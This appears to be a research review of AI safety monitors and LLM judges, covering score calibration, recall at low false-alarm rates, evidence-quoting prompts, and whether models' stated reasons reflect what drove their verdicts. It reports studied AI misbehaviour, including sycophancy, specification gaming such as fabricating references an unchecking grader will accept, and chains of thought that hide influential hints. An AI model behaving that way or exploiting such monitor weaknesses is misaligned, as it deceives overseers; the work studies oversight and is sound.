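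Tied scores are a problem because a threshold cannot separate them. If 20 harmless replies and 600 bad ones all score exactly 1.00, the operator must flag all 620 or none of them. If reasoning pushed every score to 0 or 1, only the yes-or-no verdict would be left. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows how much information that would destroy. It tested judges that checked answers to mathematics problems and measured their AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked error and a randomly picked correct answer are in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. On a set of school problems, Gemma 3 reached 0.848 using its probability of "yes", but 0.703 using only its verdict. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.873 and 0.582.

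Chegini and colleagues' results show that reasoning also reordered the cases. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and on ties, so stretching the scores cannot alter it. With reasoning, AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.855 for the trained Llama on safety but rose from 0.889 to 0.921 for QwQ-32B on sources. Ties alone are unlikely to explain a rise that large, so QwQ-32B must have put many pairs in a better order. Its recall at 1% still fell, so the ordering improved overall but got worse near the top.

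Individual verdicts also moved in both directions. On safety, the untrained Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless cases without reasoning. Reasoning corrected 705 of them and created 63 new false alarms. Stretching the scores could have moved harmless cases across the 0.5 threshold in only one direction, so reasoning did more than stretch them. The 63 new errors matter little for accuracy beside 705 corrections. Under a 1% false-alarm limit, though, 63 false alarms with near-certain scores would be enough to reach the limit on any test with 6,300 harmless cases or fewer. Even at the default threshold, this model's average accuracy on safety fell from 80.0% to 77.7% with reasoning, so it had apparently begun to miss more of the unsafe cases.

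Chegini and colleagues do not report how many scores were equal, so it is unknown how much of the loss comes from ties and how much from reordering. The two problems need different remedies. Almost any extra information can break a tie, but a harmless case at the top of the ranking needs a lower score.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) also argues that reasoning makes a monitor's scores more extreme, and it reports a similar gap. At a 1% false alarm rate, a small classifier trained only on labels caught 44.8% of harmful cases, while a larger reasoning monitor caught 10.1%. Both were trained on the GuardReasoner data, but they differ in architecture and pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

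In a controlled comparison of ordinary accuracy, Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model twice, once on the analyses with the labels and once on the labels alone. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 81.35 and 81.42 respectively. This casts some doubt on the accuracy gains from reasoning that Chegini and colleagues found for trained monitors. They took models that had learned to reason and made them skip the reasoning, which may have made direct answers look worse than they would from a model trained to give them. Na's result does not weaken their finding on recall, where direct answers did better despite any such disadvantage.

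### Judges that score one answer at a time

A judge that rates answers can lose information in the same way. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 out of 10 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. If the judge just writes its most likely rating, both answers get an 8, but their mean ratings differ, at 8.4 and 7.6. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean consistently did better than the most likely rating, whether the judge scored answers singly, compared two or ranked a list.

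Chain of thought narrowed these distributions, so their means carried less information. When the judge scored answers one at a time and the researchers took the mean, it did better without chain of thought in 30 of 40 cases. This supports the findings on monitors using a test with no false alarm limit. The judge only had to give the better answer the higher score, so stretching the scores without changing their order would not have affected the result.

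Wang and colleagues found the opposite for most of the pairwise ranking results, where chain of thought helped. This is probably because a judge that sees both answers can compare them directly, while a judge that sees one at a time has to rely on small differences between separate scores. Jayarao and colleagues also used pairs when they measured the ten-point gain from thinking. A monitor normally sees one case at a time and applies the same threshold to every case, so it is closer to the judge that scores answers one at a time.

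### Recovering the ranking

The simplest remedy Chegini and colleagues tried was an instruction to output "unsafe" only if the monitor was at least a given percentage certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, asking for 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning at a 1% false alarm rate from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction must have changed how the monitors ranked the cases, since recall at a fixed false alarm rate would have stayed the same if it had only made them less likely to flag. Perhaps the reasoning now covered the doubts about each case. Monitors that answered directly gained less from the instruction but still did better overall.

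They had more success with an ensemble that gives equal weight to both scores:

s = (s_off + s_on) / 2

Averaging the reasoning and direct scores works well when the reasoning scores cluster near 0 and 1. Within the upper cluster, the reasoning scores are nearly equal, so the direct scores determine the order. A harmless reply that scores 0.99 with reasoning but 0.09 without it averages 0.54, well below a reply that scores high with both methods.

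On CovidQA, the ensemble raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 79.2%, from 70.6% with reasoning alone. The ensemble helped less on safety, where its average recall for the five ordinary models was between 3.1 points below and 1.3 points above that of the direct answers. Its accuracy there was at most one point below the better of the two methods it combines. An operator who cares only about recall at 1% on safety could therefore skip the reasoning. If a monitor has to reason anyway, including the direct score adds only one token of output.

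Averaging several chains would address the cause more directly, because it estimates the sum over chains that a single run leaves out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 harmless replies are borderline, meaning that one chain in ten ends with "unsafe". With one chain per reply, about 20 of them will score 0.99, which is twice the 1% allowance. Averaged over many chains, all 200 score about 0.11. A bad reply for which nine chains in ten end with "unsafe" averages about 0.89, so a threshold of 0.5 separates it from all 200 borderline replies.

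Na found that taking a majority vote over resampled reasoning chains changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs, and he treats this as a sign that the chains hardly matter. He may be right about accuracy. But if a fifth of those changes corrected false alarms from a single chain, they amount to 1% of all inputs, about as many as a strict false-alarm limit allows.

The number of chains limits how fine the average can be. Eight chains can produce only nine vote shares, from 0/8 to 8/8. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error with eight chains is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 8), or about 0.16, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 84 chains. Averaging also doesn't lower the score of a harmless reply that every chain flags, so that reply stays at the top of the ranking.

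Dadkhahi and colleagues get more out of a small number of chains by looking at the margin as well as the winner. Their judge compares two answers several times and may call a tie. If a votes favour the first answer and b the second, they compute

margin = ½ ln((a + 1) / (b + 1))

A 5–4 split gives 0.09 and a 9–0 split gives 1.15, though a majority vote treats them the same. A second number measures how often the judge called a tie, and a small set of labelled examples determines how much each number counts. The method did better than majority voting on translations and on a set of chatbot answers. Weighting each vote by its probability added little, as expected if the judge is nearly certain by the end of every chain of reasoning.

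These tests measured agreement with human or reference judgments, and Wang and colleagues did not test averages over many chains. It is still unknown whether averaging brings a monitor's recall at 1% back to the level of direct answers.

### When the provider hides the probabilities

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, so their users have to get a score another way, such as by asking the model for one. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B follow its label with a confidence from 0 to 100, and compared that number with the label's token probability from the same prompt. The table gives average recall on the safety sets at a 1% false alarm rate.

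| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence caught nothing on three of the nine sets, with or without reasoning. It ranked cases much as token probabilities did, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. But a model tends to state the same few numbers, so large groups of cases tie and no threshold gives a false alarm rate near 1%. Reasoning made the stated numbers more useful, and with it they did better than token probabilities on three sets. On OpenAI's moderation set, stated confidence caught 29.0% and token probabilities caught 6.7%.

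How much recall QwQ-32B lost by reasoning evidently depends on the prompt's wording too. Using token probabilities with reasoning on, it averaged 16.8% recall when it also had to state a confidence, and 8.1% with the ordinary prompt. Reasoning still lowered its recall a great deal with either prompt.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested image-reading models as judges of web agents and found that a model did better when its prompt explained the confidence scale than when it could state a confidence freely. It also tried repeated sampling, which needs no access to probabilities. The model judged each of 910 recorded attempts at a web task eight times, and the share of "success" verdicts served as the probability. Calibrating those shares improved the evaluation, but the sampling required more than 7,200 generations.

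*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a cheaper method that protects public service chatbots in Singapore. The monitor drafts a classification, criticises it, and then gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The verdict and confidence level together produce one of six scores, from 0.0 for "safe, high confidence" to 1.0 for "attack, high confidence", so an operator has only five useful thresholds to choose from.

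The test used 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks. Judging by its precision and recall, Gemini 3 Flash at the middle threshold caught 146 attacks and raised 37 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 4.8%. A 1% limit would allow only seven false alarms. If more than seven of the 37 had high confidence, the only way to meet that limit on this scale would be to flag nothing. Combining models gives more possible scores, and pairing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5 mini raised F1 from 0.880 to 0.896, but many other pairs did worse than their better member alone.

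GPT-5.1 was the only monitor that barely had this problem, even though it wrote out its reasons before scoring. Its figures at the middle threshold imply that it caught 125 attacks, a recall of 79%, and raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.4%. Extreme scores do little harm to a monitor that raises so few false alarms by default, as was also the case for QwQ-32B on CovidQA.

Le and colleagues also turned on built-in thinking for their Gemini, Claude and GPT monitors, and F1 fell for every model. Since the monitors wrote structured reasons in both conditions, this shows only that a second round of reasoning did not help. The comparison also used only the middle threshold. The other 2026 studies with comparable measurements used small or older open models. No one seems to have tested recall at 1% with reasoning on and off for the strongest models of 2026.

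## What changes when a monitor must quote evidence

A monitor that only has to give reasons can give any reason, whether or not the text supports it. Many designers are stricter and require every flag to include an exact quote from the text being judged. To flag the bathroom reply, the monitor would have to quote the sentence that recommends mixing the two cleaners, and a human reviewer could check the flag in seconds.

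Requiring a monitor to quote evidence could reduce false alarms, because a monitor that finds nothing to quote might let the case pass. It could also increase them, because a monitor told to produce evidence might start treating harmless sentences as evidence. In the most direct test, by Yang and colleagues, false alarms rose for three of the four models with detailed published figures.

### The cases

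The test set has 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one bad response and one harmless one. In 586 pairs, the bad response is a safety or permission violation, such as a harmful answer or insecure code. In another 481, it shows sycophancy or bias, where a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt contains a hint such as "I am certain that the answer is D." The other 438 involve specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored. In one example, the task is to write a memo with three academic references, and the prompt mentions that the checker does not verify them. The bad response contains made-up references.

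Some of the harmless responses are easy to mistake for bad ones. In the gaming pairs, the harmless response does the task properly, but the monitor also sees the request, which contains the invitation to cheat. Many of the safety pairs come from an older dataset in which people marked the better of two replies. The better reply to a harmful request may still contain something harmful, so some of the false alarms in this category may be correct.

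The sycophancy labels are more reliable because Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it. A monitor could therefore catch all of these cases by solving the problems itself. GPT-4o-mini produced some of these responses and later served as a monitor, so it judged some of its own mistakes.

### Two prompts and their results

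With the direct prompt, the monitor must return a single field, true or false. With the evidence prompt, it must return the same field, followed by a list of the kinds of misbehaviour it found, each with a short description and exact quotations. It must also rate severity. A third prompt includes a few labelled examples before the case and requires only the verdict.

| Model and category | Misses, direct | Misses, evidence | Misses, examples | False alarms, direct | False alarms, evidence | False alarms, examples |
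|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | | | | | | |
| Safety | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gaming | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | | | | | | |
| Safety | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Sycophancy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
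| Gaming | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Overall | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | | | | |
| Safety | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gaming | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | | | |
| Safety | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
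| Sycophancy | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Gaming | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Overall, all four models missed fewer bad cases with the evidence prompt. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also raised many more false alarms, and since the test has equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, their accuracy fell by 3.5 to 7 points. Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds, and its accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72%. On sycophancy, DeepSeek-V3 flagged fewer cases, catching slightly fewer bad ones and raising fewer false alarms.

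These figures need some caution because they conflict with a ranking of all 22 models by miss rate. GPT-4o-mini is fourth best in that ranking, well ahead of Qwen3-14B, but in the table it has the highest overall miss rate of the four models under both main prompts. The two sets of results probably come from different runs or different ways of averaging.

### Did the monitors see better or flag more?

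Yang and colleagues do not report sensitivity (d') or the flagging threshold (c). The values below are calculated from their published rates with the standard formulas.

| Model and category | d', direct | d', evidence | c, direct | c, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | | | | |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.06 | −0.68 |
| Gaming | 0.92 | 1.18 | −0.46 | −1.06 |
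| Overall | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.34 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | | | | |
| Safety | 2.40 | unclear | −1.13 | unclear |
| Sycophancy | 1.25 | 1.37 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Gaming | 0.90 | 1.24 | −0.83 | −1.26 |
| Overall | 1.18 | 1.05 | −0.36 | −0.60 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | | |
| Safety | 1.81 | 1.91 | −0.65 | −1.37 |
| Sycophancy | 1.62 | 1.31 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Gaming | 0.68 | 0.97 | −0.47 | −1.16 |
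| Overall | 1.39 | 1.27 | −0.34 | −0.84 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | |
| Safety | 1.03 | 1.83 | −0.57 | −0.84 |
| Sycophancy | 1.11 | 1.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gaming | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.36 |
| Overall | 0.80 | 1.20 | −0.12 | −0.24 |

(A miss rate that rounds to 0.00 could mean two misses or none. For DeepSeek-V3 on safety, that puts d' with the evidence prompt anywhere from about 2.1 to 2.6, so it may have risen or fallen.)

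For the three models with more false alarms, the overall threshold dropped by 0.24 to 0.50, while d' dropped by only 0.12 to 0.15. The drop in d' may not mean that the models got worse at telling bad from harmless, because a looser threshold lowers d' by itself when the slope is below 1, and Cacioli found slopes below 1 in small models. Slopes between 0.57 and 0.78, which are within the range of most of Cacioli's, would explain the whole drop in d' for all three models.

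Combining the categories can also lower d'. Suppose a monitor has a d' of 2 on two groups of cases, but a threshold of 1 on the first and −1 on the second. Together, the groups give a hit rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 26%, for a d' of only 1.28. Something like this probably happened to DeepSeek-V3. Its d' rose on both sycophancy and gaming, but its threshold rose on sycophancy and fell on gaming, and its overall d' fell.

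Only for gaming did d' rise in every model. The gains range from 0.26 to 0.44, and with 438 pairs each has a standard error of roughly 0.12 to 0.17. Only Qwen3-14B's gain is clear on its own, but all four are positive. A looser threshold is unlikely to explain them, because the other three models would need slopes of about 1.5 or more. The evidence prompt therefore probably helped monitors recognise gaming, although the quotations may not be the reason.

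### What the extra catches cost

Suppose a company checks 10,000 responses, of which 1% are bad. At the overall rates in the test, the four monitors would produce these flags:

| Model | Bad cases caught, direct | False alarms, direct | Bad cases caught, evidence | False alarms, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 3,168 | 75 | 4,950 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83 | 4,059 | 87 | 5,247 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 3,564 | 93 | 5,742 |
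| Qwen3-14B | 70 | 3,861 | 80 | 3,564 |

With the evidence prompt, GPT-4o-mini catches 11 more bad responses than with the direct prompt but raises 1,782 more false alarms, or 162 for each extra catch. Precision falls from 2.0% to 1.5%. The company could do nearly as well by keeping the direct prompt and flagging some of the remaining responses at random. Those remaining responses include 36 bad ones and 6,732 harmless ones, so random flagging would raise 187 false alarms per extra catch on average.

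Ordinary traffic would contain fewer harmless responses that look suspicious, so it should produce fewer false alarms. A quotation would also let a reviewer check each flag faster. But with the evidence prompt, GPT-4o-mini would flag half of all harmless responses for review.

### What else the evidence prompt changed

The evidence prompt asks for the true-or-false verdict before the quotations, so unless a monitor reasons before it answers, writing the quotations can't affect the verdict, and any effect must come from the instructions. Being told to quote evidence might change the verdict, much like the effect psychologists study in people who expect to justify a decision, but the two prompts differ in too many other ways to tell.

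The direct prompt describes the monitor as "a rigorous safety auditor and behavioral judge". The evidence prompt omits that role and widens the search to include "misbehavior-driven features" that could make a response less safe or reliable, which encourages the monitor to flag more. Its output template shows a completed flag but no example of a response that passes.

Other instructions in the same prompt discourage false alarms. They direct the monitor to be "conservative", not to speculate, and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient. Here "conservative" must mean avoiding false alarms, though an auditor might take it to mean being quicker to suspect. False alarms still rose for three models, so either these instructions had little effect on the models or something else in the prompt outweighed them.

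The template also gives "Safety Issue" and "Gaming" as example categories, while the direct prompt names no kind of misbehaviour. These examples could explain why all four monitors got better at recognising gaming, and a verdict-only prompt that listed the same categories might have done just as well. The instruction to rate severity probably mattered less, since the template has no severity field and forbids extra fields.

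Labelled examples can move a model's threshold without a request for justification. They lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall c to −0.43, further than the evidence prompt did, and the model made fewer misses and fewer false alarms than with that prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-14B flagged less with the examples than with the direct prompt. Overall d' was higher with the examples than with the evidence prompt for every model except Qwen3-14B.

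An experimenter would isolate the effect of quoting by keeping the role, categories and warnings the same and changing only whether the monitor has to quote. A version in which the monitor quotes before giving its verdict would show whether finding evidence helps more than expecting to have to provide it. Each version would also need several wordings, because Weng and colleagues found that rewording alone can greatly change a monitor's scores.

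### Thinking and training

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B can both think before answering. If they did so in this test, they could have looked for quotations before giving a verdict. That might explain why Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds, but not why Gemini's false alarms rose more than any other model's.

Yang and colleagues also compare two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to think before answering and one trained to answer directly. They report a much lower miss rate for the thinking version and suggest that explicit reasoning can matter a great deal. But the two versions rank 16th and 17th of 22 by miss rate. The direct version ranks fourth best on false alarms and the thinking version ninth, so the thinking version may simply flag more. Because the two versions were trained separately, comparing them is also a weaker test than switching thinking on and off in one model. DeepSeek's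 reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3.1 are close together in the same miss-rate ranking.

Training on verdicts alone also moved the threshold. The researchers trained the direct version of Qwen3-4B on 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy, with no examples of gaming. On gaming in code, its miss rate then rose from 0.49 to 0.70, which they read as a failure to generalise. But its false alarm rate fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and by the standard formula its d' rose from 0.41 to 0.95. The trained monitor was better at separating bad code from harmless code, but it had a much higher threshold for flagging code. A lower threshold might have caught many of the cases it missed.

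### Quotable and diffuse misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues suggest that false alarms rise because safety violations tend to be explicit, so a monitor that must provide evidence can easily find something to quote and reads too much into harmless text. In their view, requiring quotations makes little difference for sycophancy because it is spread through a whole line of reasoning and seldom shows in one passage.

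The mechanism is plausible. A reply that warns against mixing bleach and ammonia contains the same alarming words as one that recommends it, and a monitor that has to quote something could easily quote them. The fever syrup reply contains no such words, and its error appears only when the monitor compares the recommended 15 millilitres with the weight and dose given elsewhere in the exchange.

The figures for the four models only partly support this account. DeepSeek-V3 fits it well, since its false alarm rate rose by 22 points on safety and fell by 6 on sycophancy. Gemini's rose by 26 points on safety and 18 on sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini shows the reverse pattern, as its false alarm rate rose by only 8 points on safety but by 30 on sycophancy, where its miss rate fell by 18. Qwen3-14B's false alarm rate fell slightly in both categories.

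The general description of the results does not match the table well either. According to the description, safety violations are the easiest to detect, but GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of them with either main prompt. Gaming is described as falling between the other two categories, but all four models had their highest false alarm rate on gaming with the evidence prompt. The description covers all 22 models, so it may be right about most of them even if it doesn't fit these four.

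Sycophancy can also be easy to quote. In the paper's example, the reasoning in the response leads towards answer D, but the response then includes the line "the metadata said the answer is A" and gives A as its answer. A better test would take one kind of misbehaviour and compare cases where the evidence is in a short, quotable passage with cases where it is spread through the response.

### Newer models checking legal citations

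*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested a similar instruction on newer models, which had to decide whether a cited page from a court case supports the claim in a legal document. For the hardest examples, Verma took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and changed only the page number, so the model saw a page from the right case that usually discussed something else.

Both prompts ask for a verdict followed by a rationale. The stricter one also tells the model to check that any quoted words appear on the page, to ignore support from elsewhere in the case, and not to claim that the page "expressly states" something unless it does. The table gives results on court opinions for six of the 14 model configurations. Recall and false alarms are in percent, and the d' values are again calculated from the published rates.

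| Model | Recall, basic | Recall, strict | False alarms, basic | False alarms, strict | d', basic | d', strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 66.2 | 11.2 | 22.7 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5 | 66.3 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8 | 73.2 | 13.1 | 19.5 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 51.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 77.9 | 11.9 | 36.4 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
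| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 67.7 | 11.0 | 13.7 | 1.39 | 1.55 |

Recall and false alarms rose for all 14 configurations, on both briefs and opinions. On court opinions, d' also rose for 12 of the 14, stayed level for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 points more of the wrong pages while its false alarms rose by one point, which a looser threshold alone is unlikely to produce. Verma's conclusion that the instruction made models "more skeptical overall, not more selective" is too pessimistic for most of them.

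These d' values are approximate because recall covers only citations that name a page, while the false alarm rate covers all valid citations. The stricter prompt also adds a worked example of the error being tested, a wrong page from the right case, and some of the gain may come from that example. GPT-5's recall rose by 14.1 points when the document quoted the case word for word and by 10.5 points when it did not, so checking quotations can account for only part of the improvement.

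By contrast, turning up GPT-5.4's reasoning with the basic prompt raised recall on court opinions by 11.3 points and lowered false alarms by 2.5 points.

### Evidence from a source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied judges that list the errors in an answer. When they numbered the sentences of the source document and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

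This judge had to point to the source, whereas the monitors in the AutoMonitor-Bench test had to quote the material they were judging. That may explain the difference. A monitor inclined to flag a response can always find a sentence in it to quote, so the quoting rule does little to stop it. A judge that must name the source sentence behind a complaint will sometimes find that there is none. No one has compared the two rules directly, and numbering the sentences may have helped by itself.

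The improvement was also small. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that telling the judge the answer's requirements removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer. A company that wants fewer false alarms might therefore do better to write down its rules than to require citations.

One checker cannot report an error without naming its evidence. It links each claim in an answer to the source, using a small model that judges only whether one statement follows from another. On answers based closely on a source, it found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than the judge. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, it did barely better than guessing.

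Training monitors may be another way to make the evidence rule work. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as AutoMonitor-Bench, found that monitors often flag harmless reasoning and proposed evidence-based judgments as a remedy. A monitor trained to give such judgments scored best on six of eight kinds of misleading hint. It differed from the other monitors in both training and output format, so its better scores may not be due to the evidence alone.

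### Right flags with the wrong evidence

Yang and colleagues scored only the verdicts. They did not check whether the quotations were accurate or showed any misbehaviour, so a monitor that flagged a bad response but quoted a harmless sentence still got credit for catching it.

Weaker models may often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested whether language models could find security flaws in code, and counted a detection as sound only if the model also identified the actual flaw. Llama-3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable code but gave correct reasoning for less than 10% of it. A reviewer who relied on its explanations would look for the wrong problem, and might dismiss a correct flag after not finding it.

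A simple program can check whether a quotation is real. Verma looked at wrong-page citations that GPT-5 had accepted where the legal document quoted the case word for word. In 92% of them, the quoted words were nowhere on the page, so a text search would have exposed the error. One accepted citation pointed to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about judging statements in context. But a text search can't tell whether a real quotation shows any harm, so the warning against mixing bleach and ammonia would pass.

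## Whether the reasons produce the verdict or are fitted to it

A monitor can quote a real sentence and describe it accurately even though something else produced its verdict. Its stated reasons are then a rationalisation. Suppose the line "Reviewed by a chemist" appears above the bathroom reply. The monitor passes the reply and explains that the advice is clear and practical. Without that line, it flags the same reply and explains that the mixture gives off toxic gas. Only the line changed, so it must have changed the verdict, but neither explanation mentions it.

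Researchers test for it in the same way. They hold the text fixed, change a cue that should not matter, and see whether the verdict and the reasons move. If x is the text and c is the cue, the verdict v of a judge that ignores the cue satisfies

P(v | x, c) = P(v | x)

and the content of its reasons should not depend on c either. When the verdict follows the cue and the reasons mention it, the judge is biased but a reader can see why. When the reasons leave it out, the reader cannot.

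Putting the reasons first does not rule this out, because the cue can steer the reasons. If "Reviewed by a chemist" leads a monitor to write three sentences about how practical the advice is, those sentences make "safe" the likely label, and the cue has produced the verdict through the reasons. Checking whether a verdict depends on the written reasoning at all requires a different test. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a great deal between tasks. A monitor could do well on that test and still fail the one with the chemist cue.

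### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the cue test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models with hints that pointed to an answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

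*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another described it as the model's own earlier choice, and a third presented it as obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters was a weak predictor of it. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key most often (79%) and their own supposed earlier choice least often (36%).

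DeepSeek-R1 reached 75% in this test, almost double its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for much of the difference. The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted matching phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, raised the overall rate to 83% and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68% to 99%.

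Models acknowledged outside influences much less often in their final answers than in their thinking. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 88% of the thinking texts and 29% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply has little room to explain how the model reached it. Either way, a reviewer who sees only a monitor's final explanation will miss most of what its thinking shows about outside influences. An operator who wants to audit a thinking monitor should therefore keep the thinking text too.

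### Labels that change a judge's verdict

Judges respond to irrelevant cues too. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They attached a made-up label to each text, then swapped the two labels and measured how much the swap changed the judge's rate of choosing the first text. The judge wrote its choice first, then a brief reason.

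On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. None of its reasons mentioned the dates. On stories, the same swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its reasons didn't mention the dates either. A date is arguably relevant to a factual answer, which may be outdated, but it is harder to defend as a measure of a story's quality. Labeling one author educated and the other uneducated moved Qwen3-235B's choices between stories by 74 points, and 13% of its reasons mentioned education.

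Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. On factual questions, 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons mentioned labels giving the authors' ethnicity, but swapping those labels moved its choices by only three points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. An auditor who searched the reasons for biased language would have wrongly flagged this judge for ethnicity and wrongly cleared GPT-4o on dates.

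The verdict came first, so these reasons could not have produced it. The experiment shows that the reasons were incomplete, but it does not settle whether writing them first would have weakened the labels' effect. Jayarao and colleagues found that built-in thinking made one small judge more consistent when irrelevant cues changed, but they did not check what its reasons mentioned.

### Equal summaries with unequal labels

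*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) compared three ways of asking for justification under the same changes of label. In most of its experiments, each judge saw a document and two summaries of it, written by the same language model with the same content but different wording. There were 1,000 such pairs. The judge could prefer either summary or call a tie, and a tie was usually the right answer. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one marked 94 as ties and the other 92.

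The labels attributed a summary either to a language model or to a traditional system that extracts sentences from the document. The judges saw them under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** the first summary carries the language-model label and the second the traditional one. (For these pairs the second label is false, since a language model wrote both.)
- **Flipped:** the same labels the other way round.
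- **Placebo:** credible-looking labels that carry no information about quality.
- **Revealed:** the judge decides under flipped labels, then sees the true ones and decides again.

The judges were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, all small open models from before 2025. Under the baseline protocol, they gave a verdict and a short explanation. Under the criterion-guided protocol, they were told to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the third protocol, evidence locking, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then used only those notes to give each summary scores from 0 to 5, and then ranked the summaries by total score.

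The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed after the true labels appeared, and the percentage of ties when there were no labels.

| Judge | Changed, baseline | Changed, criteria | Changed, locking | Ties, baseline | Ties, criteria | Ties, locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85 | 80 | 22 | 0 | 84 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 80 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 76 | 8 | 0 | 71 | 82 |
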